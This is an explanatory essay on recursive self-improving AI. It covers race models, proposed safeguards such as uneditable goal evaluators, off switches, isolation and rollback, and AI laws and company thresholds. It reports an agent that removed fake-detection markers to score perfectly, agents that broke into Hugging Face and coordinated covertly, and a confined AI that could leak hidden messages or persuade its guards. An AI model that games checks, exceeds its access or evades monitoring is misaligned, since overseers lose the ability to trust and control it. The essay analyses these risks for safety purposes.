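Anthropic is less certain, and said in a blog post quoted by Stuff, a South African technology magazine, that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". The timing is also uncertain. According to *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), Clune puts the chance of a self-improving AI at around 10% within two years and 50% within five. Even if self-improving AI is inevitable in the long run, it could still be avoidable for a decade, which might be long enough to make it safer.

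Even if it is coming soon, a careful developer who joins in doesn't necessarily reduce the danger. Suppose the existing developers have a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A more careful company joins them, with a 40% chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does. If nothing else changes, the overall risk falls to 22%. But if the extra competition makes every company rush, adding ten percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk rises to 32%, and it would have been better for the careful company to stay out.

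Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a related criticism of Anthropic in a thread that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Howard argued that if a company has the best model and wants AI to slow down, it should stop its own staff from using that model for frontier research, because otherwise it pushes the frontier forward itself. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, and would rather give everyone access to self-improving AI.

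Clune's best answer is that if everyone who worries about safety leaves, only people who worry less will remain. A careful company can also develop safety methods that its rivals adopt, which would help no matter who finishes first. This is a good reason for careful people to do safety research, but a weaker reason for them to try to finish first, because trying to may make everyone else hurry.

The argument that others will build it anyway fails for an unrestricted self-improver, even if some reckless group is certain to build one. Careful developers make a system safer by limiting what it can change, keeping control of its tests and giving it a purpose other than self-improvement. If they gave all of that up, their version would be about as dangerous as the reckless group's, and it would exist sooner.

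### Can self-improving methods fix their own flaws?

Clune's third argument has more evidence behind it. He and his colleagues have worked on several methods that search automatically for surprising abilities and failures in AI models. Rainbow Teaming generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and Automated Capability Discovery uses a model to explore what models can do. Developers can use the results to understand weaknesses and patch them automatically.

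This makes AI safer overall only if the search finds serious flaws at least as fast as self-improvement creates them. It also has to fix those flaws rather than hide them. When researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop faking tool results, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the faking. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that checking results is the main obstacle to autonomous systems, because AI is not yet good enough at judging its own work.

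Clune could point out that people caught that agent, and that retesting removed most of the unsafe programs in the access-permission experiments. But in both cases, people decided what counted as a flaw.

An unrestricted self-improver would decide what counts as a flaw by its own standard. It would have good reason to fix a bug that wasted memory, but it might see a willingness to steal processors as a useful ability. Better tools for finding flaws could even help it find the parts of its code that still restrained it.

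None of Clune's three arguments therefore supports giving an AI self-improvement as its top-level goal, and he doesn't say that they do. His company's plans are less clear. According to Schlak, the founders want an AI that poses its own research questions, solves them and learns each time, but they are guarded about how they will do it. Such an AI needs a standard for choosing its questions, and this argument depends on who sets it.

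### Why a race makes carelessness rational

The fear that someone else will build it first is much older than Clune's company. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) worried that before anyone had built a friendly AI, someone would throw together a system that "only does recursive self-improvement". He thought this would be much easier, because a team could try designs until a few worked, without knowing why, and combine them. Faster computers would make this trial and error easier, but would not help anyone work out how to make an AI friendly.

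That seems to be a reason for careful people to hurry. But Yudkowsky also argued that what an AI's designer wants doesn't matter without a technical solution to the problem of friendliness. A careful team that skips solving that problem to finish first will have no more control over the result than a careless one.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to examine why teams might skip it anyway. The model has four main variables:

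- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with taking risks.
- **s** is how much safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, or how much a team would hate to see a rival succeed. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

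Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Suppose two teams are competing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has a 50% chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 20%. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 points more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008 points. The cut also adds one percentage point of risk in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which loses it 0.005 points, so it ends up about 0.003 points better off.

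The other team reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until they reach 0.5. At that point, the gain from another small cut would be 0.01 × 0.5, the same as the loss. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the risk of disaster is now 50%. Each can expect 0.25 points, compared with 0.4 at the start and 0.5 if both had taken full precautions. Neither team wanted this result, but neither could improve its position by being more careful alone.

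When nobody knows anyone's capability, the general formula for the safety level is:

s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
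| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about capability makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader has to worry about the team just behind it. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without risking its lead.

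Extra teams usually increase the risk too, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

The exact percentages mean little, because nobody knows µ for a real race. Doubling µ to 2 in the worked example would remove the risk completely. In the model, the teams also have no way to stop, and they all understand the danger.

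Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts spending towards speed. If the market is large enough, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A company's decision to race is therefore not good evidence that it thinks success would be worth having.

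### Would rivals stop if they could watch each other?

Armstrong and colleagues' result concerns what rivals know about each other's capability. It might suggest that companies should keep their progress secret, but knowing whether a rival has stopped may have the opposite effect from knowing how capable it is.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies whose profits grow as they develop a technology, but whose research could cause a disaster that permanently ends profits for both. Either can stop permanently. If each can immediately see when the other stops and knows that the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the risk outweighs the gain from continuing alone. The first to stop knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to go on.

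Stopping is harder when rivals are slow to notice it. Suppose that continuing to race would cause a disaster after one year on average, with the other conditions the same as in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example. Two companies that trust each other to be rational could then race forever only if each took more than 15 years on average to notice that the other had stopped. Trust can therefore make up for a great deal of secrecy.

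Suppose the companies don't trust each other, and each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If it takes more than about 28 months to notice that a rival has stopped, the companies might both stop immediately or might race until disaster. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race, because the news comes soon enough that each company prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival would follow quickly.

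A modest improvement in transparency could therefore make a race worse, even if a larger improvement would make it better. But the example is very simplified. It has only two companies, neither can restart after stopping, and both know exactly how dangerous the technology is.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and restart AI development. It assumes that disaster can happen only while the best AI is above a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research advances. The companies race if the risk is low and keep pace with the threshold if it is high. At intermediate levels, they might do either. Keeping pace is harder if companies can hide their internal AI models for a time, because a company that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

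Warning others about a danger can also speed up a race. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) considers a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its model and must decide whether to warn people. The warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is making progress. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

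Rewarding warnings doesn't solve this problem. Over part of the range in Ding's model, doubling what a laboratory gains from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so warnings trigger four times as many accelerations. But if a laboratory's only reason to issue warnings is to make a shared accident less likely, Ding finds that its warnings reduce the overall risk, because it would not accept a faster rival unless the protection was worth more.

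### Is it worth winning if nobody can control the prize?

A company that builds an AI it can't direct may own the computers for a while, but it doesn't decide what happens next. Arguments for racing usually treat such an AI like a new medicine, which the winning company owns and can distribute as it chooses.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building the AI whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that nobody built it. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, argues that building is no longer always the better choice if the winner of the race is likely enough to lose control of the AI.

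Suppose a country gains 1 point if it wins with an AI it can control and loses 1 point if it loses to a rival that controls its AI. An uncontrolled AI makes both countries lose 9 points. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows one country's expected score under the post's model.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Neither builds | Only this country builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
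|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| 100% | 0 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

If the risk of disaster is 5%, the country should build whether or not its rival does, which is the usual argument for racing. At 20%, it should build only if it expects the rival to build, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If each country could be sure that the other had stopped, neither would have a reason to start again. With these numbers, the best choice changes at 10%, because disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

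If nobody can control the AI, the country gets −9 whether it builds the AI or its rival does. It therefore gains nothing by building the AI first and would do better to persuade its rival to stop.

The weak point is that the two sides may disagree about the risk. If the rival believes that the chance of losing control is only 5%, it will build anyway. A more cautious country that puts the chance at 20% should then build too, because building scores −1.8 and not building scores −2.6. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might come to tolerate a risk of losing control above 10% if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

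One side may also keep going because it is behind. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two countries in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, both countries choose to pause if losing control would do enough harm. If the harm would be somewhat smaller, a country with a large lead may pause while the one behind keeps racing because it sees a small chance to overtake.

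*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a more direct argument against racing. The main case for a national race assumes that superintelligence could defeat a great power's armed forces, but if so, it could also threaten the country that built it. To gain such an advantage, a country would need its AI's abilities to grow too quickly for rivals to catch up, and the paper argues that this is also when losing control is most likely. A rival that accepted the same assumption might attack the project's data centres before it finished. The paper doesn't estimate how likely any country is to lose control, so a government that felt very confident of keeping it could still reject the conclusion.

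Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that companies and countries are wrong to expect that they would hold the power superintelligence brings and use it well, because no human institution could reliably control such a system. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the researcher Katja Grace compares the competitors to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. The horses might contain treasure or soldiers, so seeing another city pull one in is not a good reason to pull in a bigger one. She also points out that people can race even when racing doesn't help them.

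These arguments are especially strong against an unrestricted self-improver, because its builder would have given up control deliberately rather than lost it through bad luck or poor engineering. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that expected the same result whoever built the AI would have an enmity of 0, so it would gain nothing by skimping on safety to finish first.

Someone might still want to build a controllable AI first and use it to stop a reckless group from building an unrestricted one. This is close to what Yudkowsky hoped for in 2004, and it is the best version of the argument for being first. It would work only if the controllable AI were strong enough, and that AI might need a substantial lead over a rival that could improve faster. Its builders would also have to work out how to control it before they won the race, and the more they hurried, the less likely they would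 be to succeed.

### How strong is the pressure now?

Investors have put a lot of money into self-improving AI. Recursive Superintelligence raised more than $650 million within a few months, according to Schlak. *AI面临失控？*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Inherent, a company founded by former DeepMind researchers to work on similar technology, raised $50 million. It also reports that OpenAI plans to build a truly automated AI researcher in less than two years, although OpenAI's chief scientist has asked laboratories to slow down. Investors want products that do what customers ask, so this money is evidence of pressure to build self-improving AI quickly, not of demand for an AI whose only purpose is to improve itself.

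Companies also respond quickly to news about their rivals. Ding cites OpenAI's account of how it began a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about how fluids flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This example involves mathematics rather than dangerous AI, but it suggests that even a rumour can change a laboratory's plans.

Researchers disagree about how much attention safety should get while the methods are at an early stage. In April 2026, ICLR, a leading AI conference, hosted a workshop on recursive self-improvement. Clune was among the listed speakers, and the organisers expected more than 500 people. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI, told the magazine Foom that holding the workshop was "unconscionable" and that the field was treating self-improvement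 like an obscure mathematics problem. In an interview described in Morning Answer Chicago's *David Krueger on AI*, he called recursive self-improvement insane and said no one should be doing it.

Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organisers, agreed that the workshop could have made its emphasis on safety clearer. But he told Foom that recursive self-improvement was at an early stage and that the organisers wanted to encourage many different methods. ICLR's *AI with Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the workshop's web page, lists "alignment, security, and safety" as one of six themes. The examples it gives for that theme are whether a system remains stable over a long time and whether it gets worse after an update. Checking these things matters, but it wouldn't show whether the system's goal was harmful.

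Zhuge's answer is reasonable for today's agents, which people can stop and whose tests they control. It is less reassuring if researchers improve the methods first and expect to add safety later, because any group that waited would then fall behind its competitors.

Many of the people closest to this work appear to be worried about it. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and three universities. Twenty ranked automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen said recursive self-improvement would amplify other dangers, such as biological or cyber attacks, and leave people less time to respond.

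They agreed much less about whether being first would be decisive. Only six told Field that they expected a winner-take-all result, in which the first company, government or AI to achieve recursive self-improvement could pull permanently ahead. Sixteen expressed doubts at some point about whether improvements would build on each other. If they are right, a small lead may matter much less than it would in a winner-take-all race, and a company that took more care might still catch up.

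*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the paper based on the interviews, explains that Field chose people from leading AI companies and people who had published on recursive improvement at a top venue. This was not a random sample, and people who thought the subject was a fantasy were less likely to qualify. Field also asked about AI that automates research, not about an AI whose top-level goal is to improve itself.

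Their predictions about secrecy may be the most worrying for anyone who hopes rivals will slow down together. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view, only four expected companies to publicly release AI that can do AI research, and half expected companies to keep their most capable models to themselves. Field suggests that once a model speeds up research enough, using it privately could be more valuable than selling it. Rivals would then have trouble seeing how far ahead a company was, or whether it had kept a promise to stop.

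## What could researchers build instead?

A company can choose what kind of system it builds even if it can't tell whether its rivals have stopped. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep much of the benefit of AI-driven progress without making self-improvement an AI's top-level goal. Each removes some of the freedom an unrestricted self-improver would have in order to reduce a particular danger, and a laboratory could combine them.

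| Approach | What it gives up | Danger it reduces | Could one laboratory adopt it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put another goal on top | Improvement for its own sake | Endless self-improvement that ignores side effects | Yes |
| Make some parts uneditable | Rewrites of the goal, tests and off switch | Goal drift and tampering | Yes, but it might fall behind |
| Involve people in each round | Speed | Harmful changes that nobody has time to notice | Only while people still add something |
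| Use separate services | A single AI that runs its own improvement | An agent with an open-ended goal | Yes, but others could misuse the services |
| Isolate, retest and keep a fallback | Some speed and some recent upgrades | Faults that spread or stay in use | Yes |

### Another goal on top

The smallest change is to put another goal above self-improvement, as Yudkowsky did with Friendliness. The AI would then have a reason to eventually stop upgrading itself, but the goal would have to cover everything people care about. Yampolskiy and Fox, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, warn that an AI with a single good aim, such as maximising happiness, might electrically stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

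Researchers could build an AI that learns what people want. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which the AI starts with many possible human goals, gives each a probability, and looks for the best match. Suppose such an AI is 60% sure that people want it to take over a power station to run a larger model. Taking it over gains 10 points if they do and loses 50 if they don't, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14 points. Asking first, and acting only if people agree, is worth 6 points minus any points lost by asking. An AI that valued only its own capability would not have this reason to ask. Sotala and Yampolskiy think the approach has long-term promise, but warn that an AI could do vast damage before it understood people's values.

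OpenAI, a leading developer, already says that its models should put things other than self-improvement first. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists five values, none of which is the model's own capability: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The first is the foundation. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the new version, OpenAI also tells its models to cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

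Microsoft's September 2026 draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct is even closer to the opposite of a top-level goal of self-improvement. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown, and would have to fail a task rather than work around the rules. The company was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

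Writing down an order of priorities doesn't give a model those priorities. 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* that OpenAI's current models don't fully follow the new specification and that the company is exploring new training methods. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A self-improving AI would face hard cases regularly, such as an upgrade that made it much more useful but slightly harder to correct.

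Models may apply a priority more widely if they learn the reasons for it, though the evidence on training is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained an older Claude model to advise people about ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

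But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a serious problem for a self-improving AI, because each new version could face situations that its predecessors' training never covered.

Yampolskiy and Fox want safety mechanisms that still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement without human help. If every generation had the same independent risk of losing a priority, that risk would have to be at most about one in 9,500 for the priority to have a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 generations. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk was this low would take about 28,500 trials without a failure, each a full round of self-improvement.

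A company can give its AI a different top-level goal without its rivals' agreement. It may lose some business, because a model that fails a task rather than break a rule will sometimes look worse than one that breaks the rule. But customers also have reasons to prefer a model they can stop and correct.

### Parts the AI cannot edit

If training can't make a priority last, designers could put the goal and the tests where the AI can't change them. A well-developed example is GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture), which designers could wrap around many kinds of AI. Goertzel (2014) argues informally that an AI with this structure may be able to keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence.

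Goertzel (2010) described what appears to be an earlier version in *Chinese Parent Theorem*. The title comes from a Chinese friend's remark that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep reminding it of its original goals. The design has six programs and a database of the AI's past.

| Program | What it does | Can the AI replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Operating program | Chooses the AI's actions | Yes |
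| Searcher | Looks for better programs | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates what would happen if the AI ran a given program | Yes |
| Tester | Checks the predictor against past records | No |
| Metaprogram | Runs the search and installs the best programs | No |
| Goal evaluator | Scores possible futures by the goal | No |

Suppose the goal is to cure patients, and the current operating program has an expected score of 60. The searcher finds a new program, and the predictor gives it an 80% chance of leading to a future that scores 90 and a 20% chance of one that scores 10. Its expected score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 10 = 74, so the metaprogram installs it.

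Another program might cure just as many patients but rewrite the goal evaluator to print high scores. The current evaluator gives that future a low score, because it takes the AI's internal state into account and the goal includes keeping the architecture intact. The metaprogram therefore rejects the program. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Goertzel's view that GOLEM would either pursue its original goals or stop acting. Stopping is usually a much safer way to fail than pursuing other goals.

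Goertzel began but didn't finish a proof that the 2010 design would keep its goals. His argument assumes that the goal evaluator works correctly and that nobody interferes with the hardware. The tester is another weak point, because a predictor with an excellent record could be badly wrong about a program unlike any the AI had run before. Radical self-improvement would produce many such programs.

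Goertzel thought the hardest problem would be updating the goal evaluator as the world changed without losing the spirit of the original goal. A second evaluator could supervise the first, but it would need a supervisor too, and the series would have to end with something different, such as a person or fixed code. He suggested combining the views of many people. But the AI would influence those people as they worked with it, so their goals might drift as well.

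By 2024, Goertzel had come to doubt uneditable parts, guardrails, and the use of one AI to guard another, at least for AI at or above the human level. His objection is weaker against GOLEM than against simply making parts uneditable, because GOLEM makes preserving the architecture part of the AI's own goal.

An off switch needs similar care, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey describes making the AI indifferent to a particular event, such as people detonating explosives attached to its hardware. Suppose an AI expects 100 points if it keeps running and none if people switch it off. Its designers could award it 100 points for being switched off, so it would gain nothing by resisting. But it would also gain nothing by keeping the switch, and might leave it out of the next version of itself to save space. The switch therefore has to be a part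 that the AI can't edit or has a reason to preserve.

These restrictions are more likely to work on weaker systems. Omohundro has suggested starting with tightly limited AIs, proving that they stay within their limits, and using them to help design more capable ones. Designers would still have to know which parts to restrict, and Kumar doubts that this is much easier than making all self-improvement safe.

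One laboratory could build a system like GOLEM without anyone else's agreement. The laboratory would have to pass up improvements that needed a different architecture, and a rival with fewer restrictions might move faster. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an arms race could give developers a strong incentive to loosen or remove such restrictions.

### Slower improvement, with people involved

People could also take part in every round of improvement. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, recommend that the early rounds happen slowly and that the AI improve itself in isolation as little as possible. It would need a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AIs about changes to itself. They accept that this may slow the AI down, but expect it to reduce the chance of things rapidly going wrong.

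They also want the AI to have stable top-level goals and to work out its own subgoals from them. Each top-level goal would be part of a network of related concepts, so it might keep influencing the AI even if a rewrite deleted it.

Consultation helps only if the AI cares about the answers. An AI that wanted only to improve itself would treat every consultation as a delay. Another problem, which Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, is that a plan for AIs to learn human values by working with people fails if an AI takes control before it has learned them.

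In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt proposed addressing the problem of speed by developing advanced AI sooner, because the same ideas would produce slower progress on weaker computers and leave more time to work out the ethics. That plan is much less useful now that powerful computers exist.

Goertzel and Pitt also considered an "AGI Nanny", an AI a little more capable than people but without the goal of radically improving itself. It would monitor the world and forcibly prevent anyone from building a more advanced AI until people understood enough to do so safely, and then it would give up its power. Unlike the other designs, this one deals directly with reckless rivals, but it gives one AI enormous power. They admit that nobody knows how it could gain that power ethically, and that it might behave unpredictably. It could also be harder to build than a self-improving AI.

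In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster propose making AI better at doing research with people, from thinking of ideas to running experiments. They expect this "co-improvement" to reach superintelligence faster and more safely than AI that improves itself alone.

Anthropic's tests offer some support for this, since models rarely improved on a researcher's choice when it was a good one. If this is right, carefully involving people would not put a laboratory at a competitive disadvantage, and it could do so even if others didn't. But this holds only while people contribute something that AI can't do as well. After that, a company that left them out would move faster, and safety would be the only remaining reason to involve them.

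One way to keep people useful is to make them more intelligent too. *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) proposes requiring an AI to pause before each round of self-improvement. The AI would create a test to compare its intelligence with people's, then find a way to raise people to the level it would reach next, perhaps by altering their nervous systems. If everyone advanced together, nobody would be superintelligent compared with anyone else. Cortese also thinks it would be wrong to let any single agent, even a friendly one, decide humanity's future.

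Cortese concedes that AI could change much more easily than people. An AI only has to rewrite a file, while people would need physical changes to their brains, and changing a brain too quickly might break the continuity between a person's past and future selves. If the AI needed three months for each round, but people needed ten years to develop, test and receive a treatment, waiting for people would make each round about 40 times as long. Some people would refuse the treatment. A rival could skip the wait and destroy the equality that the plan depends on, so one laboratory couldn't make it work alone.

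Cortese argues that this plan does not need a top-level goal that survives repeated rewrites. That seems mistaken, because the AI's commitment to raising human intelligence first would also have to survive every rewrite.

### Separate services instead of one agent

AI could also speed up AI research without any system improving itself. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes that separate AI systems provide services such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and searching for better architectures. Better services would help people develop still better ones, so the technology as a whole would improve recursively. Drexler thinks this is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion.

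His main example of a service is translation. A system might need superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology to translate every text well, but its task would end when it produced the translation. Pursuing more resources or a longer life would interfere with that task. The systems that developed the translator would be separate from it, and it wouldn't rewrite itself while in use. Developers could therefore test a stable product before releasing it.

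A laboratory could organise its own work like this without waiting for others. Drexler argues that because one of the services would develop new ones, the collection could do anything useful that a self-improving agent could. He concludes that there would be little incentive to build the agent. He also expects human oversight to slow the work only a little, because basic research could run quickly with relatively little guidance, and people would guide the applications as part of making a useful product.

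If Drexler is right, this approach puts developers at the smallest competitive disadvantage of any of the designs. But it would not slow an intelligence explosion, and he warns that failures, abuse and economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect. He also lists the risk that someone could use the services to build a dangerous agent.

Giving AI systems narrow tasks may not contain them either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had a narrow task, but they organised themselves through a makeshift message board. Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, but that might be true only if developers deliberately make the systems different from one another and keep them apart.

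It is also hard to keep people in charge of what the services do. Drexler expects leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because quality matters more than speed there and an AI that could decide well could also suggest good options. Sotala and Yampolskiy are less optimistic about AIs that only give advice. They point out that automated trading already happens too quickly for people to check each decision, and they cite a warning that doctors who trusted an expert system called APACHE might come to follow its recommendations automatically. A service can gain a lot of control this way without a goal of its own.

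### Isolation, current tests and a version to return to

A laboratory can add ordinary engineering precautions to any of these designs, such as confining the AI to a sealed computer. Yampolskiy and Fox consider this a stopgap, because an AI more intelligent than its guards might persuade one of them to release it. Goertzel and Pitt, by contrast, recommend keeping the AI in close contact with people while it develops.

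There may be safe ways to get help from a confined AI. Yampolskiy and Fox imagine a scientist who asks the AI which of two possible cancer cures to try first, when each will take three years of work. A dishonest answer could delay the cure by three years, but it couldn't introduce a dangerous treatment, because people designed both. The answer also needs only one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message.

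Short answers could still carry a longer message over time. Choosing one of 20 cures conveys about 4.3 bits, so one answer a day could convey almost 1,600 bits in a year, enough for about 200 characters of text. The method also restricts the AI to ideas that people have already had. A rival that let its AI invent new cures would benefit much more from it, so the pressure to relax the isolation would grow as the AI became more useful.

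Isolation has fewer drawbacks during development, and the researchers who built hyperagents have already used it. It limits what an unexpected rewrite can do, though it doesn't make an experiment completely safe.

Laboratories should also retest the version that is about to run against the current rules, and keep a copy of an earlier version to return to. This combination worked well in the access-permission experiments. For a larger system, the saved copy would need to include the model, its tools and its settings. People would have to store it where the AI couldn't change it, and retest it whenever the rules changed.

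The faster an AI improves itself, the more upgrades a laboratory must discard to return to a version that seems safe. Suppose a serious fault takes a month to appear. If the AI upgrades itself once a month, the newest version that has lasted long enough to seem safe is about one upgrade old. At ten upgrades a day, it is about 300 upgrades old. A laboratory racing its competitors would be tempted to repair the latest version instead, although repairs in the experiments were more reliable when they started from the original.

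A fallback also can't undo what a faulty AI has already done. It doesn't recover stolen data or delete copies of the AI from other people's computers, so it works best together with isolation.

Any laboratory can take these precautions alone, and they often serve its own interests, because a faulty upgrade also hurts its business. It is harder to hold back a new version for testing, or return to an old one, while a rival releases its latest. This would be easier if rivals had to do the same.

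## What limits on self-improving AI have been proposed or adopted?

A law could restrain every competitor, but none of the main AI laws in California, New York or the European Union limits how fast an AI may improve itself. They mostly require companies to describe their risks and report accidents. Companies have promised somewhat more in their own policies, but almost every plan for controlling the pace of AI research is still a proposal.

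### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

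The strictest duties in SB 53 apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with few customers could build a self-improving AI and be exempt from these duties because its revenue is too low.

The European Union's AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 offers them a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign the code agree to assess and reduce several large-scale risks, including loss of control. But the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the market. One of its recitals excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A laboratory that kept its best research model to itself might claim this exclusion, though a regulator could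 reply that a model used to build the company's next product is essential to that product.

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't cover internal AI research well enough or don't specify which indicators companies must report. Under SB 53, for example, a company could send California a summary that judged the risk low without saying how much of its research was done by AI. Quarterly reports might also be too infrequent. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, each report would cover what would now be two and a half years of progress.

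None of these rules forbids anyone to give an AI the top-level goal of improving itself.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each set thresholds for AI that can do AI research. The table gives the versions they published in 2025.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April) | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | AI research is fully automated, for example if a new generation of model takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Strong security at the lower threshold, and a halt to development at the higher one until it has worked out suitable safeguards |
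| Google DeepMind (September) | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |
| Anthropic (May) | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | AI could fit about two years of progress into one | Stronger security at each threshold, and a written case that it has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals |

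Companies can rewrite these policies at any time. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one built around regular risk reports, and dropped its promise to unilaterally stop training if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI's promise to halt is the firmest in the table, but OpenAI decides whether its own model has reached the threshold for halting.

The thresholds also measure how much research an AI can do or speed up, regardless of its goals. An obedient research assistant might cross all of them, and a weak AI would cross none even if its top-level goal were to improve itself.

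On 19 August 2026, 杨 reported in a Wallstreetcn headline that OpenAI was still pausing its training of frontier models because their abilities had grown faster than expected and the company's safeguards needed upgrading. Three weeks earlier, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz mentioned a podcast in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of at least a partial halt.

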